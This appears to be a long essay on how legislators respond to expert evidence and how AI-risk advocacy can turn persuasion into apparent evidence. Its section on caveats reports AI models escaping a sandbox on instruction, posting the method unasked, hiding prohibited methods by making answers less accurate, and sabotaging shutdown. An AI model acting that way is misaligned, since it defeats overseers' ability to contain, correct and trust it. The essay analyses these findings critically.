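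*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) provides a harder test, using an experiment in a real legislature. Zelizer ran it as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a southern state. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he explains that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. He picked four of the bills at random for each legislator and provided about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion covering all four. He could then compare support for the bills he had discussed with support for those he had not.

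The briefings raised the rate at which legislators cosponsored bills by 60%. Zelizer had to talk to about 20 legislators to persuade one to cosponsor a bill, which he calls a relatively modest effect. In one briefing, he pointed out a flaw in the bill's drafting, and legislators who heard about it were less likely to cosponsor the bill and to vote for it. So legislators responded to what Zelizer told them about a bill, and not only out of goodwill towards whatever the caucus was discussing.

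He also found that the information polarised legislators. Those already inclined to support a bill came round to it, while those unlikely to support it stayed unconvinced. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but the same pattern could equally arise among people who weigh evidence perfectly. Suppose a legislator cosponsors a bill only if she thinks it is more likely than not to do good, and a briefing in its favour has a likelihood ratio of 2. A legislator who starts at 40% rises to 57% and cosponsors, while one who starts at 5% rises to about 10% and doesn't. Both have updated correctly, but a researcher counting cosponsors would see only the first one respond.

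Legislators also influenced one another. Members of this legislature shared offices, and their assistants sat together and talked all day. When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he looked at whether a briefing also affected the legislator's office mate. Combining the two years, he estimated that for every five legislators who signed because of a briefing, about three more signed because of a colleague. Christian Fong told the same Niskanen Center podcast that he had found something similar in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on matters the committee dealt with.

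Copying a well-informed colleague is a sensible way to save time, but it means that many people on a long list of supporters may not have judged the issue for themselves.

Zelizer warns against extending his estimates to contested subjects. Bills about veterans are popular and not very partisan, and few legislators had strong views on them before he arrived. Even there, support did not guarantee that a bill would pass. One appealing bill would have kept students in military training from running out of scholarship money before they graduated, but it failed because it cost too much.

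### Do officials notice how strong the evidence is?

Lee and Zelizer each show that officials respond to what experts tell them. Neither study varied the quality of the evidence, so their results can't show whether officials respond more to strong evidence than to weak. That is the more important question for AI, where a minister may hear about a careful trial and a flimsy one in the same week.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this directly. They recruited 400 people, mainly at the workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these.

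The participants considered hypothetical programmes that gave families cash or provided school meals to raise school enrolment. They first assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects. Then they saw two study results, one of which was randomly chosen to be well above or well below what they had expected. The results were shown with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none. Finally, they assigned the probabilities again.

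Under simple assumptions, Bayes' rule tells us how far someone should move:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = *u*² / (*u*² + *s*²)

Here *u* is how uncertain the person was beforehand and *s* is how uncertain the study's result is, both as standard deviations. Suppose an official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points, with *u* = 1, and a study finds an increase of 5. If the study is precise, with *s* = 1, *k* is 1/2 and the official should raise that estimate to 4. If the study is imprecise, with *s* = 3, *k* is 1/10 and the official should raise it only to 3.2. The official should move less in the second case because the evidence is weaker. The likelihood ratio favouring a true effect of 5 over a true effect of 3 is about 7 in the precise study, but only about 1.25 in the imprecise one.

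The participants distinguished between precise and imprecise results much less than this. They also changed their views more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Together, these two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. They were also overconfident. The range they were 95% sure contained the truth was 31% narrower than it should have been.

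Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, practitioners and researchers. People with professional expertise in evaluating evidence apparently made much the same mistakes in handling new results. But policymakers initially expected the programmes to work better than researchers did, and were more certain of it, although they knew less about the programmes.

The officials in this experiment learned from the evidence, and Vivalt and Coville found that researchers made the same mistakes. This also fits poorly with the view that officials simply reason towards their party's position. Responding too strongly to good news matters most obviously when officials judge a policy. An official who sees an encouraging pilot study of some AI regulation may become too confident about how much of the risk it would remove. Officials may also be slow to accept bad news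 about the danger itself, but we can't learn that from an experiment on school enrolment.

Participants took more account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw an equivalent margin of error. Similarly, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment in Brazil that mayors and other municipal officials valued studies with larger samples more. These officials would also pay to learn the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. An official will probably understand the weakness of a worrying result better if an advocate says it came from only a dozen people than if the advocate quotes a confidence interval.

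### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

None of these experiments concerned human extinction. The fullest account of what happens when advocates raise it with lawmakers comes from ControlAI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

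García Martínez opens with the list of people who signed the 2023 warning that AI poses an extinction risk, rather than with the claim itself. Going straight from that claim to AI escaping human control can seem abrupt to someone who doesn't know the background, and the list gives her a way to introduce it. Some parliamentarians are surprised, or even uncomfortable, to learn that the people building the technology signed the warning. She tells them that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern. Her listeners then want to know more, so she can explain how developers build AI systems. How much the signatures prove is a separate question, which a politician may never consider once the conversation has moved on.

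She also brings opinion polls. YouGov, working with ControlAI, found that 79% of people in the UK supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. These figures help politicians, who have to choose among many causes, see which ones their constituents care about. They are also relevant to the decision, because a democratic legislature has reason to consider what voters want. But most of the people polled know no more than the politician about whether AI could escape control, so their answers are very weak evidence about whether the risk is real.

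Press cuttings work well in meetings with policymakers. García Martínez brings recent articles to hers, and the parliamentarian usually asks to keep them as soon as she takes them out. The cuttings show that the subject is getting attention, and they give the parliamentarian something to read later. Some report research, such as a *Times* article about tests in which a model tried to avoid being shut down. A reader could learn something about the danger from that article, but how much depends on the tests, not on the newspaper's decision to cover them.

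Her analogies come from industries that must demonstrate safety first. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load before anyone drives across it. Drug companies have to complete several phases of trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Her formal argument is that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors have strict safety standards, and so AI should have them too. Someone who disagrees has to argue either that the comparison fails or that the existing standards are excessive.

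This is a fair argument about policy if the listener already accepts that AI is dangerous enough for the comparison. It can't show that AI is dangerous, because its first premise assumes that. We know that bridges can collapse because some have, and engineers can calculate the loads that would bring one down. The analogy is more helpful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof when the risk is uncertain, since a new drug has to pass trials even if nobody has shown that it is harmful.

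García Martínez wants her arguments to be easy to repeat, because a politician who joins a campaign will have to explain why. One of her favourites is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data rather than writing its abilities line by line. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest. She tries new arguments on staffers first, since they ask more questions and say frankly what isn't working. She also notices when a parliamentarian writes something down.

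This is a good way to find out what persuades people, but it would also work for a false claim, because a staffer can be interested in an argument that is clear or striking but wrong.

Her account also describes parliamentarians' objections. Some thought the task was hopeless, since governments haven't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. One told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, because that is what boards are for. This is a simple version of the superforecasters' optimism that people would correct the problem in time. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always function perfectly. Most people will agree that they don't, which keeps the conversation going but doesn't show how often a board would fail when the stakes were this high.

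### What the signatures measure

Parliamentarians are usually polite to visitors, so García Martínez judges a meeting by the action that follows rather than by its friendliness. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed ControlAI's statement, even though people had told her team at the start that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded.

By 5 May 2026, a year later, ControlAI had increased its total to 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings, lgonza and a co-author report in their comparison of the group with other campaigns. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting started, so dividing 125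 by 160 does not give the same figure.

Better briefings might explain the rise from a third to almost half, but newspapers were also writing more about AI, AI systems were becoming more capable, and later lawmakers could see that dozens of colleagues had already signed. Zelizer's experiment gives us reason to expect that seeing those signatures mattered. The two rates may also count different groups of lawmakers, because only the later one explicitly excludes those who supported the campaign before their meeting.

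In the statement, the signatories first report the 2023 warning and who made it, which is accurate whether or not the risk is large. They then praise specialised AI for helping growth and public services, say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign all of this while thinking extinction very unlikely. The signatures show considerable support for regulation and a willingness to be publicly associated with the warning, but not how likely any signatory thinks extinction is.

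The evaluators describe ControlAI's outreach as one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns they found in recent British politics. Their figures support this if we count all parliamentarians. ControlAI gained about eight a month, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider its closest equivalent, gained fewer than four. The comparison changes if we count only MPs. The approximate monthly rates below are the evaluators' totals divided by the length of each campaign.

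| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on AI and superintelligence | about 46 | 16 | 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 3 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10 |

ControlAI was level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but those two had big advantages. Polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and raised a subject that few politicians had considered. It had about three people working on it in the UK, who also spent part of their time on peers and devolved legislators. Its record is impressive for its size, but whether it is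 unusually fast depends on what one counts.

The Big Ask also ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. When the evaluators wrote, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored it, but the Commons had not yet considered it.

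Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers, and ministers mostly hear from others. The evaluators counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. lgonza and the co-author rightly say that such meetings are part of a minister's job and do not by themselves prove undue influence, but they do make success with backbenchers an uncertain guide to what moves ministers.

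The sign-up rates themselves warrant caution. The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI was also able to comment on a draft. The evaluators took the ControlAI figures from the group's own website, its impact report and its staff. Outsiders can check who has publicly supported a campaign, but it is harder to check how many others attended a briefing and declined.

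Lawmakers also chose whether to accept the invitation. Those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email, so a 48.5% success rate among them doesn't mean that briefing every member of Parliament would win over half of them. ControlAI also didn't randomise whom it invited or how it opened each meeting. It could have written to a random half of Parliament first and compared the two halves a few months later, or tossed a coin before each meeting to decide which opening to use. Without such a test, the belief that the list of names works better than the bare claim rests on the experience of a practised and observant advocate, who may well be right.

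### An evening at Harvard

One attempt to measure changes in people's estimates of the risk itself took place at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

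*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of asking audience members the same questions before and after the event. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely without interference. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

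The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, much less than the jump from 50% to 70% that the midpoints of the two ranges suggest, and 61% of the respondents gave the same answer both times. Of those who changed their answers, 29 went higher and 6 went lower. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for it to rise, and ended at 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

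The effect depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

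Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because the arguments were new to them, while the experts had presumably already taken them into account. But if the arguments are strong and that is the whole explanation, the experts should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. Instead, all the groups started with about the same estimates, and after an hour the people less familiar with the subject tended to give higher ones than the more familiar people. Perhaps people who study the subject for longer also encounter good counterarguments, or perhaps the initial effect wears off. The survey included only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

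The newcomers matter most for anyone who briefs politicians, because most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew little about AI. If those parliamentarians resemble the Harvard newcomers, a single meeting can change their opinions more than anyone else's, but they are also the least able to judge whether it should. The Harvard newcomers' confidence rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

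The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates before the talk were already far above the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers afterward, although the poll was anonymous. No comparison group attended a different lecture, and the second survey, taken right after the event, can't show whether the change lasted. The speaker and the moderator reported the results themselves.

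Their paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise in estimates. This compares the claim that people who changed their answer were more likely to move up than down, at the rate observed that evening, with the claim that both directions were equally likely. The ratio is good evidence that estimates rose during the event, but it would be the same if everything Soares said about AI were false.

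## How does a persuasive argument come to be taken for evidence?

People come to treat a persuasive argument as evidence in small steps, though hardly anyone would say outright that a danger must be real because a talk about it won the audience over. Most of the steps look reasonable at the time, and none requires anyone to lie. People shorten a finding to fit on a page, count the same authority twice, judge a scenario likely because it is coherent, or hear a warning so often that it begins to sound like common knowledge.

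### Caveats fall away

In *AI Safety Briefing*, Torres (2026) condenses the case for prohibiting superintelligence into a four-page handout for congressional offices. In the first paragraph he writes that AI systems have already "escaped secured environments" and "deceived researchers". He names a source for each incident he describes later, so a reader with enough time can check them.

The escape comes from *System Card* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer, known as a sandbox, and message the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Then, without being asked, the model posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

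Torres reports the posting and makes clear that nobody asked for it. But he leaves out the instruction to escape, and he introduces this incident and others as things that AI systems did "without being instructed or trained to act this way". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a more careful summary. *Incident 1613* includes the instruction and puts the posting in its title.

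The omission changes what the incident is evidence of. A model that breaks out on request has shown that it can, which should worry anyone relying on sandboxes. But an obedient model would have tried just as hard, so the escape is almost no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. The posting is more informative about its goals. Anthropic also notes that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights, the numbers it would need to copy to run independently of the company.

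The nearest match for "deceived researchers" in Anthropic's report is a few cover-ups during internal testing. Early versions of the model did things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. One obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate. This is deception by any ordinary standard, but it happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. A rare failure can still matter, since a million interactions a day could produce up to ten cover-ups. But someone who reads only "deceived researchers" can't tell whether it happened once or constantly.

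Sometimes a writer overstates a finding by changing a single verb. Anthropic found evidence in about 29% of transcripts that the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. Torres writes that the model "recognized" that it was being tested in 29% of safety audits.

Another line in the handout takes its number from one experiment and its description from another. Torres writes that OpenAI's best model sabotaged the mechanism for switching it off in 79 of 100 tests, although the testers had told it to allow this. The tests were by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how a model was working through simple maths problems when it received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, which did not include an instruction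 to allow it. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", the number fell to 7 in 100, as Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 414*.

The instruction matters because a model that carries on after being told to allow shutdown is disobeying, while a model without that instruction may carry on simply because someone told it to solve the problems. Torres could honestly have used a larger number. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the later journal version that he cites, found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Even that figure supports only a limited conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve other models look more like evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates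 the finding that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

Probability estimates can change in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, with perhaps a 10% or 20% risk that they would not. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes him at 25%. Torres presents a range of 10 to 25% as a quotation without giving a date or occasion, although he dates the quotations from Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton.

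| Source | Whose estimate | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Amodei | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" |
| Axios | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Torres, first page | "Anthropic's CEO" | 10–25% | Civilizational catastrophe |
| Torres, last page | "The CEOs building these systems" | 10–25% | Civilizational catastrophe |
| *Meeting Cheat Sheet* | Experts who disagree | 10–50%, and "even the floor is 10%" | How risky AI is |

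By the last row, one man's rough guess has become the lowest estimate any expert gives, which is false. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 2%, and the median AI researcher in the largest survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. An official who believed the cheat sheet would dismiss both estimates as fringe opinions. The same document suggests telling the official that nobody boards an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, which is a good analogy only if the 10% is right.

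When people cut a long report to a page, qualifications are the easiest part to drop because the sentences still make sense without them. On his first page, Torres quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety methods "could easily be inadequate". The whole sentence, which he gives on his third page, limits the warning to significantly more advanced systems and to the case where there is no further progress.

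But summaries also leave out alarming material that takes a while to explain. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matches what its developers intend, but also thinks it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. People trust a more capable model with harder tasks and watch it less closely, so its rare failures do more damage. Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, and that a 24-hour safety review beforehand missed the most concerning behaviour. Torres mentions none of this, although it would have helped his case.

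### One authority, counted several times

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* advises advocates to begin with who is concerned, show the list of signatories to a statement on extinction and "let the names land". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at the start, and Torres's handout puts the number above 695.

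The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact, so we can be confident that the people listed really signed. They include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and people who wrote standard AI textbooks, but no leader from Meta. The list is good evidence that concern about extinction is respectable among people who know the technology well, which is what the Center wanted to establish. In its introduction to the statement, the Center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them.

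The signatures are weaker evidence of what each person believes. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, explains that he signed although he does not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considers risks worth taking seriously but not panicking about. The headlines surprised him, and he concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. He may be unusual, and many signatories have expressed much greater fear elsewhere, but nobody can tell from the list how many read the sentence as he did.

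The Center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed to a different claim, that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside reducing the risk of nuclear war. A government might sensibly give equal priority to a less probable danger if fewer people were working on it.

The statement then gained a second set of supporters when 125 British parliamentarians signed a text for ControlAI that begins by citing it. lgonza and a co-author describe that text as a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", which presents a report that experts had called for action as the lawmakers' own recognition of the danger. Torres includes a *Guardian* headline about the parliamentarians among the news stories in his handout. An aide in Washington who reads the handout sees the experts' names on one page and the British lawmakers' support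 on another, and may take them for two separate reasons to worry.

To see how little the second adds, return to the legislator who starts at 10% and moves to 18% after seeing the experts' signatures, which have a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio for both sets of signatures together is

2 × P(lawmakers sign, given the list and a real danger) / P(lawmakers sign, given the list and no real danger)

If the lawmakers know nothing about the danger except what the list told them, they are equally likely to sign in either case, so the fraction is 1 and the estimate stays at 18%. If the aide instead treats each of the 125 signatures as a separate judgement with a fraction of only 1.05, the fractions multiply to about 445 and the estimate jumps from 18% to 99%. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The aide makes the same mistake,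 because all 125 signatures rest on the same list.

The fraction could rise above 1 if the lawmakers had made their own enquiries, such as by questioning officials or hearing from sceptics, and would have refused to sign if they had found the case weak. A few probably did make such enquiries. But most of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI met knew little about AI, and it is hard to form an independent opinion of an argument while being briefed by the people making it. Their signatures are far more useful to a politician who wants to know whether colleagues would support a bill.

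### A coherent story feels probable

A list of names doesn't show how AI would cause a catastrophe, so advocates often tell legislators a story. A story becomes more convincing as its events lead naturally into one another, but each added event makes the whole story less likely. People who judge the whole story to be more likely than one of its events alone are making a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

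In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone. The mention of an invasion raised their estimates by giving them a reason to imagine a suspension.

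Consider an AI scenario with five steps. A company automates most of its AI research. The resulting systems outperform people at almost everything. Their goals differ from the ones the company intended. The company's tests fail to reveal this. The systems then escape human control. Suppose that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

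If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is only 33% likely, but a reader who finds each step plausible may think it is about 80% likely. Adding a sixth step with a 50% chance, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing the model, makes the story more gripping but lowers its probability to 16%.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, accuses writers about AI risk of exploiting this weakness. The critic's main targets are *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critic argues that a narrative makes a chain of events look probable or even inevitable because it follows the logic of a story, and that someone can always write another story with a different ending. One of the book's parables fits two different conclusions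 so well that it can't be evidence for either. In it, alchemists keep trying to turn lead into gold although the king will execute them if they fail. The critic took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which companies would go bankrupt trying to build. Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI safe.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that a scenario illustrates one path among many. A catastrophe is at least as probable as any single story that ends in one, and ten mutually exclusive stories with a 3% chance each would add up to 30%. Showing that the detailed scenario in *AI 2027* is very unlikely therefore does little to show that AI is safe. But the defender still has to say what the other paths are and roughly how likely they are. There are also many paths to a good outcome, and readers cannot compare the two if a writer describes only the bad ones.

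A scenario can reasonably change someone's mind if they had put the risk near zero because they couldn't see how it would happen. One plausible path removes that reason for doubt, and a legislator who asks "How so?" is asking for one. Once the path is clear, adding characters' names or the month in which the model escapes should not make it seem any more likely.

The critic also counts only rigorous studies corroborated by other studies as evidence, which is a stricter standard than the likelihood-ratio definition. One commenter answered that benchmark results and measured trends in AI progress are still evidence, even if they are weak and people draw exaggerated conclusions from them. The commenter is right under the likelihood-ratio definition, but the critic is right that results on coding tasks show much less about other kinds of work.

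### Success at persuading looks like confirmation

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this can make a fear feed on itself, in a process they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a fear, newspapers report it, and it becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible. More people then voice it, which gives the newspapers more to report. Some join in because they assume the others know something, and some because doubting a popular fear in public looks callous or foolish. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump, where they thought the alarm had gone far beyond the evidence of harm to health.

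The 2023 statement shows parts of this process. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the experts' statement as affirming that belief. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, drew a stronger conclusion. He said in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". The signatures do show that many people working on AI take the threats seriously, which was part of his point, but whether the threats are real depends on the AI systems themselves. ControlAI later took polls and press cuttings to its meetings with lawmakers, and the lawmakers' support produced new headlines for other advocates to use.

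A cascade can mislead people even when each of them reasons sensibly. Imagine that lawmakers consider a warning one after another and think it equally likely to be true or false. Each studies the evidence privately and judges it correctly 60% of the time. The first two are convinced and sign. The third is unconvinced, but two colleagues' judgements outweigh one, so the third signs too. Everyone after that faces the same two revealing signatures and does the same, whatever they privately think. A hundred names may then appear on the list, but they contain no more information than the first two. The probability that the warning is true, given those two, is

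0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

so there is still a 31% chance that all hundred lawmakers have endorsed a false alarm.

Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real danger that people have neglected. It is unclear whether a cascade has been driving American opinion on AI. Axios reports Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If warnings and headlines had been feeding a cascade among the general public, that share should have risen. But the surveys asked about AI in general, so worry about extinction in particular could have grown without changing the result.

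People make the opposite mistake when they treat an unpopular or unpersuasive argument as evidence that the risk isn't real. Before 2023, an outsider might have noticed how few prominent researchers spoke publicly about extinction and concluded that few were worried. If the Center for AI Safety is right that people found it difficult to speak, their silence was poor evidence of what they thought. ControlAI's early advisers believed that no politician would sign a text that mentioned extinction. They were wrong, but even if every politician had refused, that would not have been evidence about AI itself.

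The forum critic comes close to this mistake in a comment on *AI 2027* by suggesting that scientists' failure to adopt its forecasting model shows that they don't regard it as a solid foundation. But the critic also writes that the scenario has not been the subject of any major academic discussion. Most scientists haven't examined the model, so they can't have rejected it.

Rejection is informative when reviewers have examined an argument carefully and would probably have accepted it if it were sound. Suppose careful reviewers reject 20% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones. Their rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4, for the claim that the argument is sound, and should considerably lower confidence in it. A busy legislative office might ignore 95% of sound arguments and 97% of unsound ones. The ratio is then about 0.98, so an advocate who gets no reply has learned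 almost nothing about whether the argument is sound. Even a careful rejection counts only against the argument the reviewers read, because there may be a good argument for the same danger.

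## What happened when climate scientists tried to be both effective and honest?

In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who speak in public face a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they owe people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. As human beings, they want to prevent a potentially disastrous change in the climate, and for that they need public support and a great deal of media coverage. So, Schneider said, scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said that each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

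Critics often quote the remark without its last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake only after the article was in print.

Schneider (1996) replied in the American Physical Society's newsletter that he had been complaining about sound bites, not recommending exaggeration. He had used "honest" to mean giving all the caveats and "effective" to mean presenting all the plausible threats, and nobody gets enough time on television to do either. He suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they publish at every length from editorials to books so that anyone who had heard the short version could look up the rest. He also wanted them to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is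 are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a value judgment.

His reply answers the charge that he advised scientists to lie, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. A scientist who describes three frightening possibilities and leaves out the doubts may mislead the audience without saying anything false. This is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence selected by someone who wants a particular conclusion. Books can include the caveats, but a member of Congress with 13 meetings a day is unlikely to read them.

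The political theorist Dennis Thompson thinks scientists have a duty to warn about climate change and a second duty to protect the knowledge that gives them their authority. In *The Professional Ethics of Witnessing Professionals*, Thompson (2020) advises them not to oversimplify, overplay the consensus in their field or claim authority beyond their expertise. Climate scientists and their allies have at times done all three, and enough time has passed to check some of their warnings against what happened.

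### Hansen's testimony in June 1988

James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to the Senate about global warming three times in three years, and few people noticed the first two. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) compares the three testimonies. In 1986 Hansen began with the capabilities and limits of climate models, then showed a map so confusing that Senator John Chafee asked him to slow down and explain what the green meant. In November 1987 he again spent more time on methods and uncertainties than on results. The *Washington Post* published one article about the first hearing and none about the second.

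James Hansen opened his Senate testimony on 23 June 1988 with his conclusions. He said that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of summer heat waves. Only one sentence of his speech, near the end, was about the need for better models and observations. His written statement still acknowledged "major uncertainties", much as Schneider would later recommend.

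The next day Hansen was on the front page of the *New York Times*. In 1981, 38% of Americans polled had heard of the greenhouse effect. Grist's *A climate hero* (2008) puts the figure at 68% in the months after the hearing, and Besel cites a 1989 poll in which it was 79%. Members of Congress introduced 32 climate bills by the end of 1988, but none became law.

Besel gives much of the credit to Hansen's clearer speaking, but 1988 was also a year of record heat and a drought that stopped barges on the Mississippi. It was about 100°F in Washington on the day of the hearing. Senator Tim Wirth, who ran it, had also moved Hansen up to speak first in case the television crews left early. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much the clearer speaking contributed.

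The heat at the hearing was partly planned. Hansen had suggested a summer hearing after the failure in November, and an aide to Wirth told Grist that they had tried to work out when Washington would be really hot. In 2007 Wirth told the television programme *Frontline* that his staff had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work, but in 2015 he told the *Washington Post* that this was untrue. The newspaper also reported that the timetable for a bill had determined the date.

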